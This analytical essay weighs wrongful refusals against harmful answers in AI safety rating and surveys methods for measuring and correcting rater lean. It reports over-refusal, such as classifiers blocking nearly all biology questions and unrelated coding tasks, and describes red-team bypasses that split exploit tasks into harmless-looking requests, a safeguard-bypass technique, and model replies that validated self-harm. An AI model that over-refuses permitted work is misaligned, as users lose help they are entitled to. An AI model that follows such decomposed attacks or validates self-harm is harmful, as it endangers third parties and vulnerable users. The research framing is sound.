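A rater who refuses most doubtful requests may be right to do so if answering a harmful request would do far more damage than refusing a harmless one. The right amount of caution depends on the ratio between the two harms, which varies widely by subject.

### The threshold for refusing

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. R is the cost of refusing a harmless request, C is the cost of answering a harmful one, and correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing then has an expected cost of (1 − p)R, and answering has an expected cost of pC. Refusing is cheaper when pC is greater than (1 − p)R, which rearranges to

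p > R / (R + C)

If C is 50 times R, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If C is five times R, it is 1/6, or about 17%.

Suppose two raters read a question about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, and both put the chance of harm at 8%. One thinks a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, so she prefers the refusal. The other thinks it is five times as bad and prefers the answer. Their labels conflict even though both follow the formula. To resolve the conflict, the developer would have to tell them how much weight to give each mistake. Teaching them to recognize harmful requests wouldn't help, because they already agree on the chance of harm.

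C and R both depend on what else is available to the user. C includes only the harm the answer adds, so it is small if the same information is in any library. R is small if the refused user can easily get help elsewhere.

C is often uncertain, in which case the formula should use its average. If there is a 90% chance that C is 5R and a 10% chance that it is 500R, the average is 54.5R and the threshold is 1.8%. A small chance of catastrophe can therefore justify refusing requests that are almost certainly harmless. The case for caution about pathogens relies heavily on this reasoning.

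### One lean for every subject

A pool of raters that leans the same way on every subject will get some subjects wrong. Suppose people ask 1,000 questions about medication and 1,000 about pathogens. In each group, 8% are harmful, and the raters can't tell which. The table gives the total cost of each policy, in multiples of R.

| Subject | Refuse all | Answer all |
|---|---|---|
| Medication (C = 5R) | 920 | 400 |
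| Pathogens (C = 50R) | 920 | 4,000 |

Answering the medication questions and refusing the pathogen questions does the least harm, with a total of 1,320. The total is 1,840 for refusing everything and 4,400 for answering everything, so if the raters had to lean the same way on both subjects, leaning toward refusal would be better.

But people presumably ask about medication much more often than about pathogens. With 20,000 medication questions and the same 1,000 pathogen questions, the total loss is 19,320 for refusing everything, 12,000 for answering everything, and 8,920 for treating the subjects separately. Anyone arguing for a general lean toward caution therefore has to consider how many harmless requests it would affect, as well as how bad the worst outcome would be.

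### Partial answers

Raters and models often have a third option, which is to give general information and leave out the dangerous details. Suppose a partial answer gives a harmless user 60% of the value of a full answer, and gives a harmful user 10% of the help. Its expected cost is

0.1pC + 0.4(1 − p)R

Comparing this with the other two costs gives the cheapest response for each probability of harm:

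| | Answer fully | Answer partly | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 5R | p below 8% | 8% to 55% | above 55% |
| C = 50R | p below 0.9% | 0.9% to 11% | above 11% |

Allowing partial answers raises the threshold for refusing from 17% to 55% when C is five times R. Partial answers then replace many refusals, but they also replace some full answers. They are worth giving only if they preserve a larger share of the value than of the harm. That is hard for a request for working attack code, because the useful part is also the dangerous part, but easy for a question about how vaccines work.

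OpenAI has based a training method on a similar idea. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the older approach as teaching a model either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. The paper argues that this works well for openly malicious requests but is unreliable when the intent is unclear. The approach suits biology and cybersecurity especially badly, because a general answer may be safe while a detailed one could help an attacker.

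OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person could be planning a holiday show, doing a school project or building explosives. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced in GPT-5, rewards the model for being as helpful as possible within safety constraints. OpenAI reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal-based training.

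A rater who applies this standard judges how much the response would help someone do harm, and no longer has to guess what the user intends. The rater can still lean toward refusing or permitting, for example by treating general chemistry as dangerous, but the mistake is easier to check because others can read the response.

*Let Them Down Easy!* found that users accept partial answers more readily than other refusals, but it gives no precise rule for what to withhold. It warns that a partial answer could still contain harmful information or seem to approve of a harmful aim. Its partial answers also sound cooperative and don't mention that anything is missing. That could be dangerous in medicine, where a patient might act on an incomplete answer. The nine language models it tested gave partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal.

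### What wrongful refusals cost

Some of the best recent evidence on the downsides of caution comes from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they do, a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

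Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The block affected people who wanted to understand their symptoms or lab results, students learning biology, and healthcare workers with clinical questions. This caution came from the developer's settings, not from raters' leanings, but the effects on users are similar.

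In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It also checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for either good or harm. So most of the earlier fallbacks were for requests Anthropic was willing to allow once its classifier was more precise.

Professional researchers gained less, because the August version still handed over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Fable 5 therefore remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Such work can be hard to distinguish from weapons research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company said its protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold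 with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions. If that speedup is typical, biologists lose a lot of time because of the refusals.

Security safeguards have also affected unrelated work. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a gap between their scores shows how the safeguards affect performance. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber safeguards triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5. Blocking defensive work can leave software less secure, so some wrongful refusals also harm people other than the user.

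Users lose less when a request is sent to a weaker model than when it is refused. If the weaker model provides 90% of the value, R falls to a tenth of what it was. If C was originally 50 times R, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.2%, so a developer can justify intervening much more often. But this reduces the loss least for experts, who may need the abilities that the weaker model lacks.

### Who bears the cost of refusals

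Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This should reduce the harm that mistaken refusals do to established laboratories and security companies. Students, hobbyists and independent researchers probably find it harder to qualify, so they are likely to bear more of the remaining harm.

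Some users can also face more refusals than others because of the subjects they raise. Chehbouni and colleagues' small GPT-2 model, for example, refused safe prompts about some ethnic groups far more often than safe prompts about age. The gap may be smaller in current products, but a low average rate of over-refusal could hide a similar pattern in any model.

Some refused users may move to a less careful system, which would fit Kireyev and Vitorino's estimate that refusals help weaker open-source models compete. In the experiment with assigned motives, a flat refusal reduced people's stated willingness to use the chatbot again more than any other response. A refusal prevents no harm if a malicious user gets the same answer elsewhere, and a harmless user who leaves may end up with a model that handles later, more dangerous questions badly. Neither study tracked where refused users went.

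### What wrongful answers cost

Self-harm is one of the most visible concerns. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility. The complaint doesn't establish what caused his death, but it shows how serious the consequences of a bad response could be.

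A person in distress who mentions suicide and gets a stock refusal may lose a chance to find help, so R is high as well as C. The threshold depends on the ratio between them, so a high C alone doesn't make refusing an obviously safe default whenever someone mentions suicide. A supportive reply that withholds information about methods is usually better than either a refusal or a full answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 illustrates how hard such conversations are. A simulated user talked to the model about suicide or self-harm over several turns, and graders checked whether the model behaved appropriately throughout. The model did so in 60% of conversations (±14 percentage points) without a system prompt and 94% (±7 points) with the prompt from Anthropic's consumer product.

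Many of these failures may have had little to do with refusing too rarely. Reviewers found that the model sometimes agreed that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions, or reinforced a user's fears about seeking help, even while discouraging self-harm and pointing to human support. A rater who judged only whether the model had refused would miss these problems.

### Does the answer make harm easier?

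For weapons and cyberattacks, C depends largely on uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people could already do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory, with or without help from language models. Earlier evidence came mostly from benchmarks, which can't show whether a beginner knows what to ask or has the manual skill to follow the instructions. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had the results judged independently.

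Access to the models did not significantly affect whether participants completed a core set of tasks. This is evidence against mid-2025 models giving beginners a large uplift. It doesn't rule out a modest one, and it can't show what later models would do or how much they would help trained biologists.

Anthropic judges its newer models to be riskier. It says Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it can't replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new one. Both findings can be true, because the models are more than a year apart and the tests differ. Anthropic relied on its own human-run and automated evaluations, which may overstate what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

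Differences between models are easier to measure in cybersecurity. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a complete working exploit in 98% of 250 attempts, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5. For this kind of task, an unrestricted answer from Mythos 5.1 would help an attacker much more than one from Claude Opus 5.

Even a well-chosen threshold can miss attacks split into harmless-looking parts. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get around Fable 5.1's safeguards. In ten sessions, testers broke a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these sessions ended with a working exploit, but only after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results alone, so Fable 5.1 may have added little.

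A rater who saw only one of those requests would have been right to permit it. Making raters more cautious would block some of them, along with many ordinary programming requests. A system that monitors whole conversations or accounts has a better chance of recognizing the attack.

### Which mistakes get noticed

Harmful answers can lead to lawsuits, news stories and government orders. Soon after Fable 5's launch, the US government imposed export controls because of a technique for bypassing the model's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone, including people who never asked about security. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned on July 1 with a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

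Wrongful refusals usually attract less attention. Each one may waste only a few minutes of a user's time, and a developer can see in its logs that the model refused without being able to tell that the refusal was wrong. Even when users notice a problem, they may misjudge the cause. According to paddo, Fable 5 users complained in July that the model had become less intelligent. An outside benchmark showed that the model hadn't changed, and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

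This difference in visibility could push developers toward caution. Suppose a harmful answer is five times as bad as a needless refusal, but the developer adds another 10R for the bad publicity it fears. Its own threshold is then 1/16, about 6%, instead of 17%. Competition pushes the other way, because losing customers after a refusal raises the developer's R. Which pressure is stronger probably varies by company and subject.

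Raters may face similar pressure. If a contractor reprimands raters for approving a dangerous response but not for rejecting a harmless one, they are safer choosing the refusal. This is conjecture, and such pressure can't be the only influence on ratings, because the crowd workers in DICES were much more permissive than Google's experts.

Users' ratings have a different gap, because the person who rates an answer gets its benefits, while the victim of a scam or cyberattack it made possible has no chance to rate it. User feedback therefore leaves out much of C, and it also reflects users' general preference for compliance. A developer that trains on this feedback needs some other way to account for harm to third parties.

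### Error rates in 2026

Current models make few mistakes of either kind on Anthropic's standard tests. The table uses the company's figures for single requests in seven languages. "Alone" means without a system prompt, and "in product" means with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer product. A response counts as harmful if the graders said it would facilitate the harm.

| Model | Harmful responses, alone | Over-refusal, alone | Harmful responses, in product | Over-refusal, in product |
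|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |

For every model, the system prompt reduced harmful responses and increased over-refusal. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose 10,000 people ask about these subjects and 1% of the requests are harmful. Fable 5.1's prompt would prevent about 5 harmful responses and add about 34 wrongful refusals, so it is worth using if a harmful response is at least seven times as bad as a wrongful refusal. With Sonnet 5, the prompt would prevent between 2 and 3 harmful responses and add about 94 wrongful refusals, so a harmful response would have to be at least 37 times as bad.

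If only one request in a thousand is harmful, the required ratio for Fable 5.1 rises to about 70. A prompt that makes sense for a public chatbot could therefore be too cautious for a company whose users are all doctors.

The harmful-response rates include some debatable cases. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without a prompt came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to give an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Many such answers discouraged drug use, but the graders counted them as harmful because they included practical detail. Anthropic says this grading is deliberately strict. A public-health worker trying to reduce deaths among people who already use drugs might count some of these responses as correct.

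Anthropic ran the over-refusal tests without the classifiers, so the over-refusal rates don't count classifier interventions. Fable 5 refused 0.59% of harmless requests in the product test, but at launch its classifiers intervened in up to 5% of sessions. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since a session can contain many requests and some interventions were correct. Still, users probably met more unnecessary restrictions than the refusal rate alone suggests.

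Error rates are higher when the model works as a coding agent, meaning that it can run programs and edit files. In a test with 61 malicious prompts and 61 acceptable ones, each run ten times, the results without extra safeguards were:

| Model | Malicious requests not refused | Acceptable requests without successful help |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.4% | 0.3% |
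| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9.3% | 1.0% |

Opus 5 was the most permissive on both measures. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 refused malicious requests equally often, but Sonnet 5 failed on three times as many acceptable ones, so it was worse at telling the two kinds apart. In its system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but over-refused more often.

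### How developers weigh the costs

Anthropic comes close to describing the threshold in its constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document about the model's intended values. The constitution says Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Claude can help with other tasks even if most of the people asking mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefits are large. The formula implies that C is about a thousand or a million times R for the first kind of task, and smaller than R for the second. The constitution also warns that excessive caution has real drawbacks.

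OpenAI reorganized its public guidance, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Its foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, alongside harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness applies only within firm boundaries set by OpenAI. The new structure seems to favor helping with requests inside those boundaries, but it leaves open how raters should weigh an 8% chance of harm.

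Anthropic chose a broad block on biology for Fable 5, even though it knew the block would frustrate legitimate users. It argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It could have held the model back for weeks or months while it built more precise classifiers, but users in every other field would have had to wait too. By that reasoning, the broad block was less harmful than a delay.

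That is a good argument for a temporary margin of safety in a dangerous field. It is a weaker argument for keeping the margin, since the August update removed most of the biology fallbacks while still generally catching the content Anthropic wanted to block. Anthropic has also made a finer distinction in cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to be involved.

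The argument also supports cautious classifiers more than cautious raters. A developer can give each classifier its own threshold and retrain it within weeks, as Anthropic did. A lean in the raters' labels becomes part of the model and can spread to subjects where C is small. If classifiers already cover the most dangerous subjects, raters can judge requests on other subjects by the harm that errors there usually cause. Developers who release a model's weights can rely less on this approach, because anyone can run the model without the classifiers.

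## How can a lean be measured and corrected?

A developer can measure a lean by mixing items with known answers into the raters' work and counting mistaken refusals separately from mistaken permissions. Correcting a lean is harder. Clearer questions and feedback can shift a rater's threshold, and carefully built training data can make the model depend less on raters. But every method needs a reference standard, and critics object that the standard may itself lean one way.

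### Hidden gold items

A gold item is a request or response that already has a gold label. Raters see it in their normal queue without knowing it is a test. The developer then calculates the share of safe gold items each rater flagged and the share of unsafe ones they missed.

A rater's measured miss rate on unsafe items is often unreliable. If a developer draws 200 gold items at random from a queue in which 5% of items are unsafe, only about 10 will be unsafe. If a rater misses two of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate runs from 3% to 56%. With 100 unsafe items and 20 misses, it runs from 13% to 29%. Gold sets therefore need a much higher share of unsafe items than the queue has.

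They also need borderline items, because a lean changes verdicts on these, but experts disagree about them most. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI responses to health questions met set criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall, 1.9% for responses with pass rates above 94%, and 38.5% for those with pass rates below 50%. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since near-unanimous approval leaves little room for disagreement, but a smaller effect remained after correcting for that.

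A developer who keeps only the gold items on which all experts agree will have a test that most leaning raters pass. It would be better to keep the contested items too and record how many experts chose each label. A rater who flags nearly all the items on which the experts split evenly is more cautious than the experts, even though none of those verdicts is clearly wrong.

### Why agreement can't reveal a shared lean

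Agreement statistics compare raters with one another, not with a reference. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response about mental health, suicide or emotional reliance was desirable. The figures don't show which way the clinicians erred, or whether some were consistently stricter. If two clinicians disagree on 25 of 100 responses, one of them might be stricter in 24 of those 25 cases, or in only 12. Counting these cases would show whether one clinician was stricter than the other, but not whether both leaned the same way.

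The HealthBench data have the same limitation. Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. These physicians therefore applied similar thresholds, but both numbers could have been about the same if all 186 had been too lenient by the same amount.

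### Error matrices

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each rater's errors without knowing the right answers. Each rater gets an error matrix, which records how often they give each verdict for each true label. A cautious rater's might look like this:

| True label | Rater says "safe" | Rater says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 20% |
| Unsafe | 5% | 95% |

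The method first treats the majority vote as the truth and calculates each rater's matrix against it. It then uses the matrices to recalculate the probability that each item is unsafe, uses those probabilities to update the matrices, and repeats these two steps until the results barely change.

How strongly a verdict counts as evidence depends on who gave it and which verdict it was. A cautious rater's "safe" is much stronger evidence than their "unsafe". When the rater in the table says "unsafe", the odds that the item is unsafe go up by a factor of 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75. When the same rater says "safe", those odds fall to a sixteenth of what they were.

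Suppose 13% of items are unsafe, and this rater flags an item that a permissive colleague passes. The colleague flags 50% of unsafe items and passes 98% of safe ones. The probability that the item is unsafe is then about 27%, so the method would label it safe.

Without gold labels, this approach fails when most raters share a lean. If most of them flag every question about drugs, the method labels those questions unsafe and records the one accurate rater as permissive. It also assumes raters err independently, which isn't true if they all react to the same alarming words. Entering the gold labels as known answers helps with both problems, at least for items that resemble the gold ones.

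### Severity models

Researchers who study essay marking and speaking tests often use many-facet Rasch models, which estimate how severe each examiner is. For safe and unsafe verdicts, the simplest version is

log-odds that rater j flags item i = hᵢ − tⱼ

where hᵢ is how harmful the item looks to the pool and tⱼ is the rater's threshold. If one rater's threshold is a point lower than another's, they will flag 73% of the time an item that the other flags half the time. Unlike an error matrix, the model assumes that raters differ only in their thresholds and are equally good at telling harmful from harmless.

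Adding 1 to every h and every t leaves the predictions unchanged, so the model can rank raters from cautious to permissive but can't locate the correct threshold. Analysts often set the average severity to zero, which defines the pool's overall lean as zero. Gold items solve this too, because they show how often a rater with a given threshold flags items known to be safe.

Raters also have to judge some of the same items. If one rater sees only medical questions and another only violent ones, a difference in how often they favor refusal could come from the raters or from the questions. This gives developers a statistical reason to rotate raters between queues, in addition to limiting how long anyone spends on distressing material.

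Adjusting for severity helps more when raters differ more in how severe they are. It would achieve little among the HealthBench physicians. But trainee anesthesiologists differed widely in how leniently they evaluated their teachers, and *Adjusting for Resident Rater Leniency or Severity Improves the Reliability* found that correcting for these differences made the evaluations more reliable.

### Do higher scores mean more harm?

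Raters who use a scale can also differ in how well their scores follow the severity of a harm. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues proposed two metrics for this in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (March 2025). Both metrics need reference labels that mark each item as safe or unsafe. These labels can come from raters trained in the guidelines or from the rest of the crowd.

Monotonic precision area covers small steps on the scale. Let Precision(s) be the share of items with score s that the reference calls unsafe. For each score s, the calculation is

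Y(s) = sum over i from 0 to s − 1 of [Precision(s) − highest Precision among scores 0 to i]

The metric adds up Y(s) for all the scores and divides by the largest possible total, which is 6 when scores run from 0 to 4. Suppose that, according to the reference, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the items a rater scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are unsafe. The metric is then 0.60. If the shares are 10%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 80%, it drops to 0.47, because the items this rater scores 3 are no more likely to be unsafe than those scored 1.

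Weighted recall area covers the broad distinction between safe and unsafe:

sum over s of P(a safe item scores below s) × P(an unsafe item scores exactly s)

This equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so a rater who gives everything a 4 gets zero. Mishra and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the two metrics.

Neither metric measures a lean, because both stay the same if a rater adds a point to every score and the scale has room for it. They come closer to measuring sensitivity than the criterion, but they do help a developer decide what to do about a strict rater. Moving the cut-off for "unsafe" will fix the problem if the rater's scores follow severity well, but not otherwise.

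The researchers applied the metrics to DIVE, the set of generated images described earlier, and compared groups defined by combinations of ethnicity, age and gender. With policy raters' labels as the reference, Latino and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the other groups. With the crowd as the reference, Black groups scored lowest on both metrics. The same ratings can therefore make different groups look unresponsive, depending on whose judgment defines severity.

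In a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores. The comments came from websites where that age group is most active, so they may have scored higher because they understood the slang better.

### Correcting the count

Once a developer knows a pool's two error rates, it can estimate how many items are really unsafe. Epidemiologists have used the formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. Call the share of unsafe items that the pool flags its catch rate, and the share of safe items that it passes its clear rate. Then

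true unsafe share = (flagged share + clear rate − 1) / (catch rate + clear rate − 1)

Suppose a pool of raters flags 30% of items as unsafe, catching 95% of the unsafe ones and clearing 80% of the safe ones. The true share of unsafe items is (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.75, or about 13%. In 1,000 items, the pool would flag 127 of the 133 unsafe ones and 173 of the 867 safe ones. More than half of its flags are mistakes, but the formula doesn't show which ones.

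*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to AI judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. If the developer in this example had measured those rates on 100 safe and 100 unsafe gold items, the interval would run from about 2% to 22%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clear rate, because most items in the queue are safe. Adding 300 safe gold items would narrow the interval to about 7% to 19%. Lee and colleagues recommend using a small pilot to decide how many gold items of each kind to collect.

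They also show when the uncorrected figure is too high. It overstates the unsafe share whenever the true share is below

(1 − clear rate) / (2 − clear rate − catch rate)

This threshold is 80% for the pool above, so it would exaggerate harm in almost any realistic queue. A permissive pool that catches 50% of unsafe items and clears 98% of safe ones has a threshold of about 4%, so it would understate harm in any queue where a larger share of items is unsafe.

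The gold set and the queue can have different proportions of unsafe items without biasing the estimate, but the pool's error rates on safe items and on unsafe items must be the same in both. If the gold items are easier than the queue items, the correction will be too small.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a related mistake, which is to correct one model's results with error rates measured on another. Suppose 13% of model A's responses are unsafe, and the developer measures the pool's error rates on A. Only 10% of model B's responses are unsafe, but B's writing style leads the pool to flag 25% of its safe responses, compared with 20% of A's. The pool then flags 32% of B's responses overall. If the developer corrects that figure with the rates measured on A, 16% of B's responses appear to be unsafe, which makes B look worse than A although it is safer.

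The formula also can't recover problems that a judge never flags. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge that monitored agents handling transactions flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the flagged share is zero, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less.

### Asking a different question

The wording of a question can change the threshold that raters apply. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, apartment pets and forum comments, each banning three features. Some participants saw the rule and judged whether an item broke it. Others never saw the rule and only said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any reported feature as a violation. In each setting, 20 people in each condition labeled 2,000 items.

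The answers about features yielded more violations in all four settings, by an average of under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. Combining three questions, which gives a rater three chances to report something, can't fully explain the gap, because people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often when they didn't know about the rule. The difference persisted when the researchers told them the context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. Models trained on the feature labels also found more violations than people who judged directly whether the rule was broken.

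A developer who has raters fill in a checklist of harms, and counts any "yes" as unsafe, may therefore get more cautious labels than one who asks them whether the response breaks the policy. If the written policy is the standard, asking about the policy is closer to what the developer wants to know. However, Balagopalan and colleagues had no gold labels, so their experiment shows that the threshold moved but not which threshold was right.

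Raters may also need more information. In the HealthBench data, missing context or ambiguous wording in a case more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. For borderline requests, a developer could give raters the whole conversation and describe the intended users. The improvement might be modest, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

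### Training and expertise

Most research on training examiners concerns consistency. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites the language-testing researcher Sara Weigle's conclusion that training can make raters more consistent with themselves but can't make them all score identically. *Rater severity differences in English as a second language speaking assessment* compared teachers who had attended rater training with teachers who hadn't. The two groups' severities differed by a statistically insignificant 0.06 points on the log-odds scale, enough to change a 50% chance to 51.5%. Within each group, the teachers' severities varied by more than four times the measurement error.

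That study didn't assign teachers to training at random, and the courses probably weren't designed to correct a particular lean. Training on borderline safety requests, with worked examples of both needless refusals and harmful answers, could work better. A developer would have to measure both error rates before and after training to find out, because raters can agree more without becoming more accurate. Suppose one rater flags 10% of safe items and another flags 30%. Training that brings both to 30% would make them agree more but give the pool a stronger cautious lean.

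Experts' lean also needs to be measured, because experts have their own thresholds for judging a response unsafe. Google's safety experts, for example, differed from the DICES crowd.

### Feedback that moves the threshold

The evidence for feedback is better, and comes from studies in which people search images for rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews trials that measured the criterion as well as accuracy. As in the dot experiments, feedback generally made people more reluctant to report rare targets. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, this happened to both experts and novices looking for cancerous blood cells. Neither group's threshold shifted significantly without feedback.

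The content of the feedback also matters. In a mammogram task, summaries that exaggerated how many cancers people had missed made them flag too readily, reversing the usual effect. Another approach is to give people a short burst of common targets with full feedback before they return to rare ones. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that this seemed to help, while most of the other interventions one group of researchers tried in the laboratory failed.

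By analogy, a developer could correct a permissive pool by giving raters a batch of gold items that includes many harmful ones and telling them about each one they miss. For a cautious pool, the batch would contain mostly harmless items that look suspicious, and raters would get feedback on false alarms. Either method could overcorrect, so the developer would need to check the result with fresh gold items.

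These trials used X-rays, road hazards and blood cells, where a target is either present or absent. A safety rater who gets a message saying "this response was acceptable" may think the developer is wrong. The message might still change what the rater clicks, but it's uncertain whether the effect would be as large as in the trials or would last.

### Balancing the training data

A developer can also correct a lean when combining ratings. In the earlier example of five cautious raters, a majority vote wrongly flagged a borderline request 68% of the time. Requiring four flags instead of three would lower this to 34%. For a clearly harmful request that each rater catches 95% of the time, the four-flag rule lowers the catch rate only from 99.9% to 97.7%. The developer can use gold items to find the rule that best balances wrong flags against missed harmful requests.

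Another option is to build pairs of responses whose ranking is known in advance. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report for an open model from Nvidia, describes how the company did this for its reward model:

| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe response | A harmful answer |
| Safe | An ordinary answer that passed a safety check | A needless refusal |

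Nvidia obtained the harmful answers by using jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) or by asking directly and keeping the outputs that a safety classifier flagged. It produced the needless refusals by telling models to refuse safe prompts. Five open models wrote the candidates. Nvidia then filtered them and chose one pair at random for each prompt.

A simple calculation shows why both kinds of pair are necessary. Suppose a reward model's only input were whether a response was a refusal. If refusals win three times as often as they lose, as in the data from OpenAI's failed run, the Bradley-Terry model gives every refusal a bonus of ln 3, or about 1.1 points. If they win and lose equally often, the bonus is zero, and a reward model can predict the labels only by using the request.

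Equal numbers aren't enough, though. In the experiments on refusal triggers, harmless examples helped mainly when they closely resembled the harmful ones, so pairs based on ordinary safe prompts might do little for borderline requests. If needless refusals sound different from justified ones, the reward model might also learn to penalize a style of refusing. Nvidia's description of the method includes no comparison with a model trained without these pairs, so it doesn't show how much they reduced over-refusal.

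This approach takes the choice between responses away from raters, but the labels still depend on somebody's judgment of which prompts are safe. If the people or classifiers that sorted the prompts were too cautious, the model will learn to refuse too much, however well balanced the pairs are. Nvidia's next model has a more detailed policy. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the company defined several response modes tied to its safety guidelines and treated the choice between them as a classification problem. A developer can then check for more specific errors than wrongly refusing or wrongly complying.

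If a reward model already has a lean, the developer can offset it with a penalty on unwanted refusals or with explicit rules, as described in earlier sections.

### Whose lean do gold labels correct?

Gold labels come from the developer or its chosen experts, so critics can argue that calibration replaces the raters' lean with the developer's. Calibration can also remove raters who notice harms that the policy omits. Suppose 80 raters match the gold labels 95% of the time, and 20 raters from a minority group match them 85% of the time because they see some insults differently. A developer that requires 90% accuracy will dismiss all 20. The pool's average accuracy then rises from 93% to 95%, which looks like an improvement, but the developer has lost the evidence that raters disagreed about those insults.

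DIVE suggests that a developer who checks policy raters against an automated safety classifier could find reassuring agreement on images that much of the public would object to. Rastogi and colleagues compared the study's policy raters with two such classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three rated the same 51% of the images safe, including 307 of the 450 bias images, and all three missed many bias images that the diverse crowd found harmful. When choosing the images, the researchers favored ones the policy raters had passed, but they didn't use the classifiers' outputs.

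However, giving up gold labels wouldn't make a dataset neutral, because the standard would then depend on who happened to sign up, how they understood the task and how the developer combined their answers. Raters who miss instructions for fraud because they don't recognize them are making a mistake, not expressing a minority view.

Mishra and colleagues distinguish trained raters, who apply a set of guidelines, from crowd raters, who report what they themselves find harmful. Gold labels make sense for trained raters, because a rater can misapply a rule whether or not the rule is good. Crowd raters are asked for their own views, so marking them wrong for disagreeing with the developer defeats the purpose of asking. A developer can collect both kinds of rating, using the trained raters' to train the model and the crowd's to look for problems in the policy.

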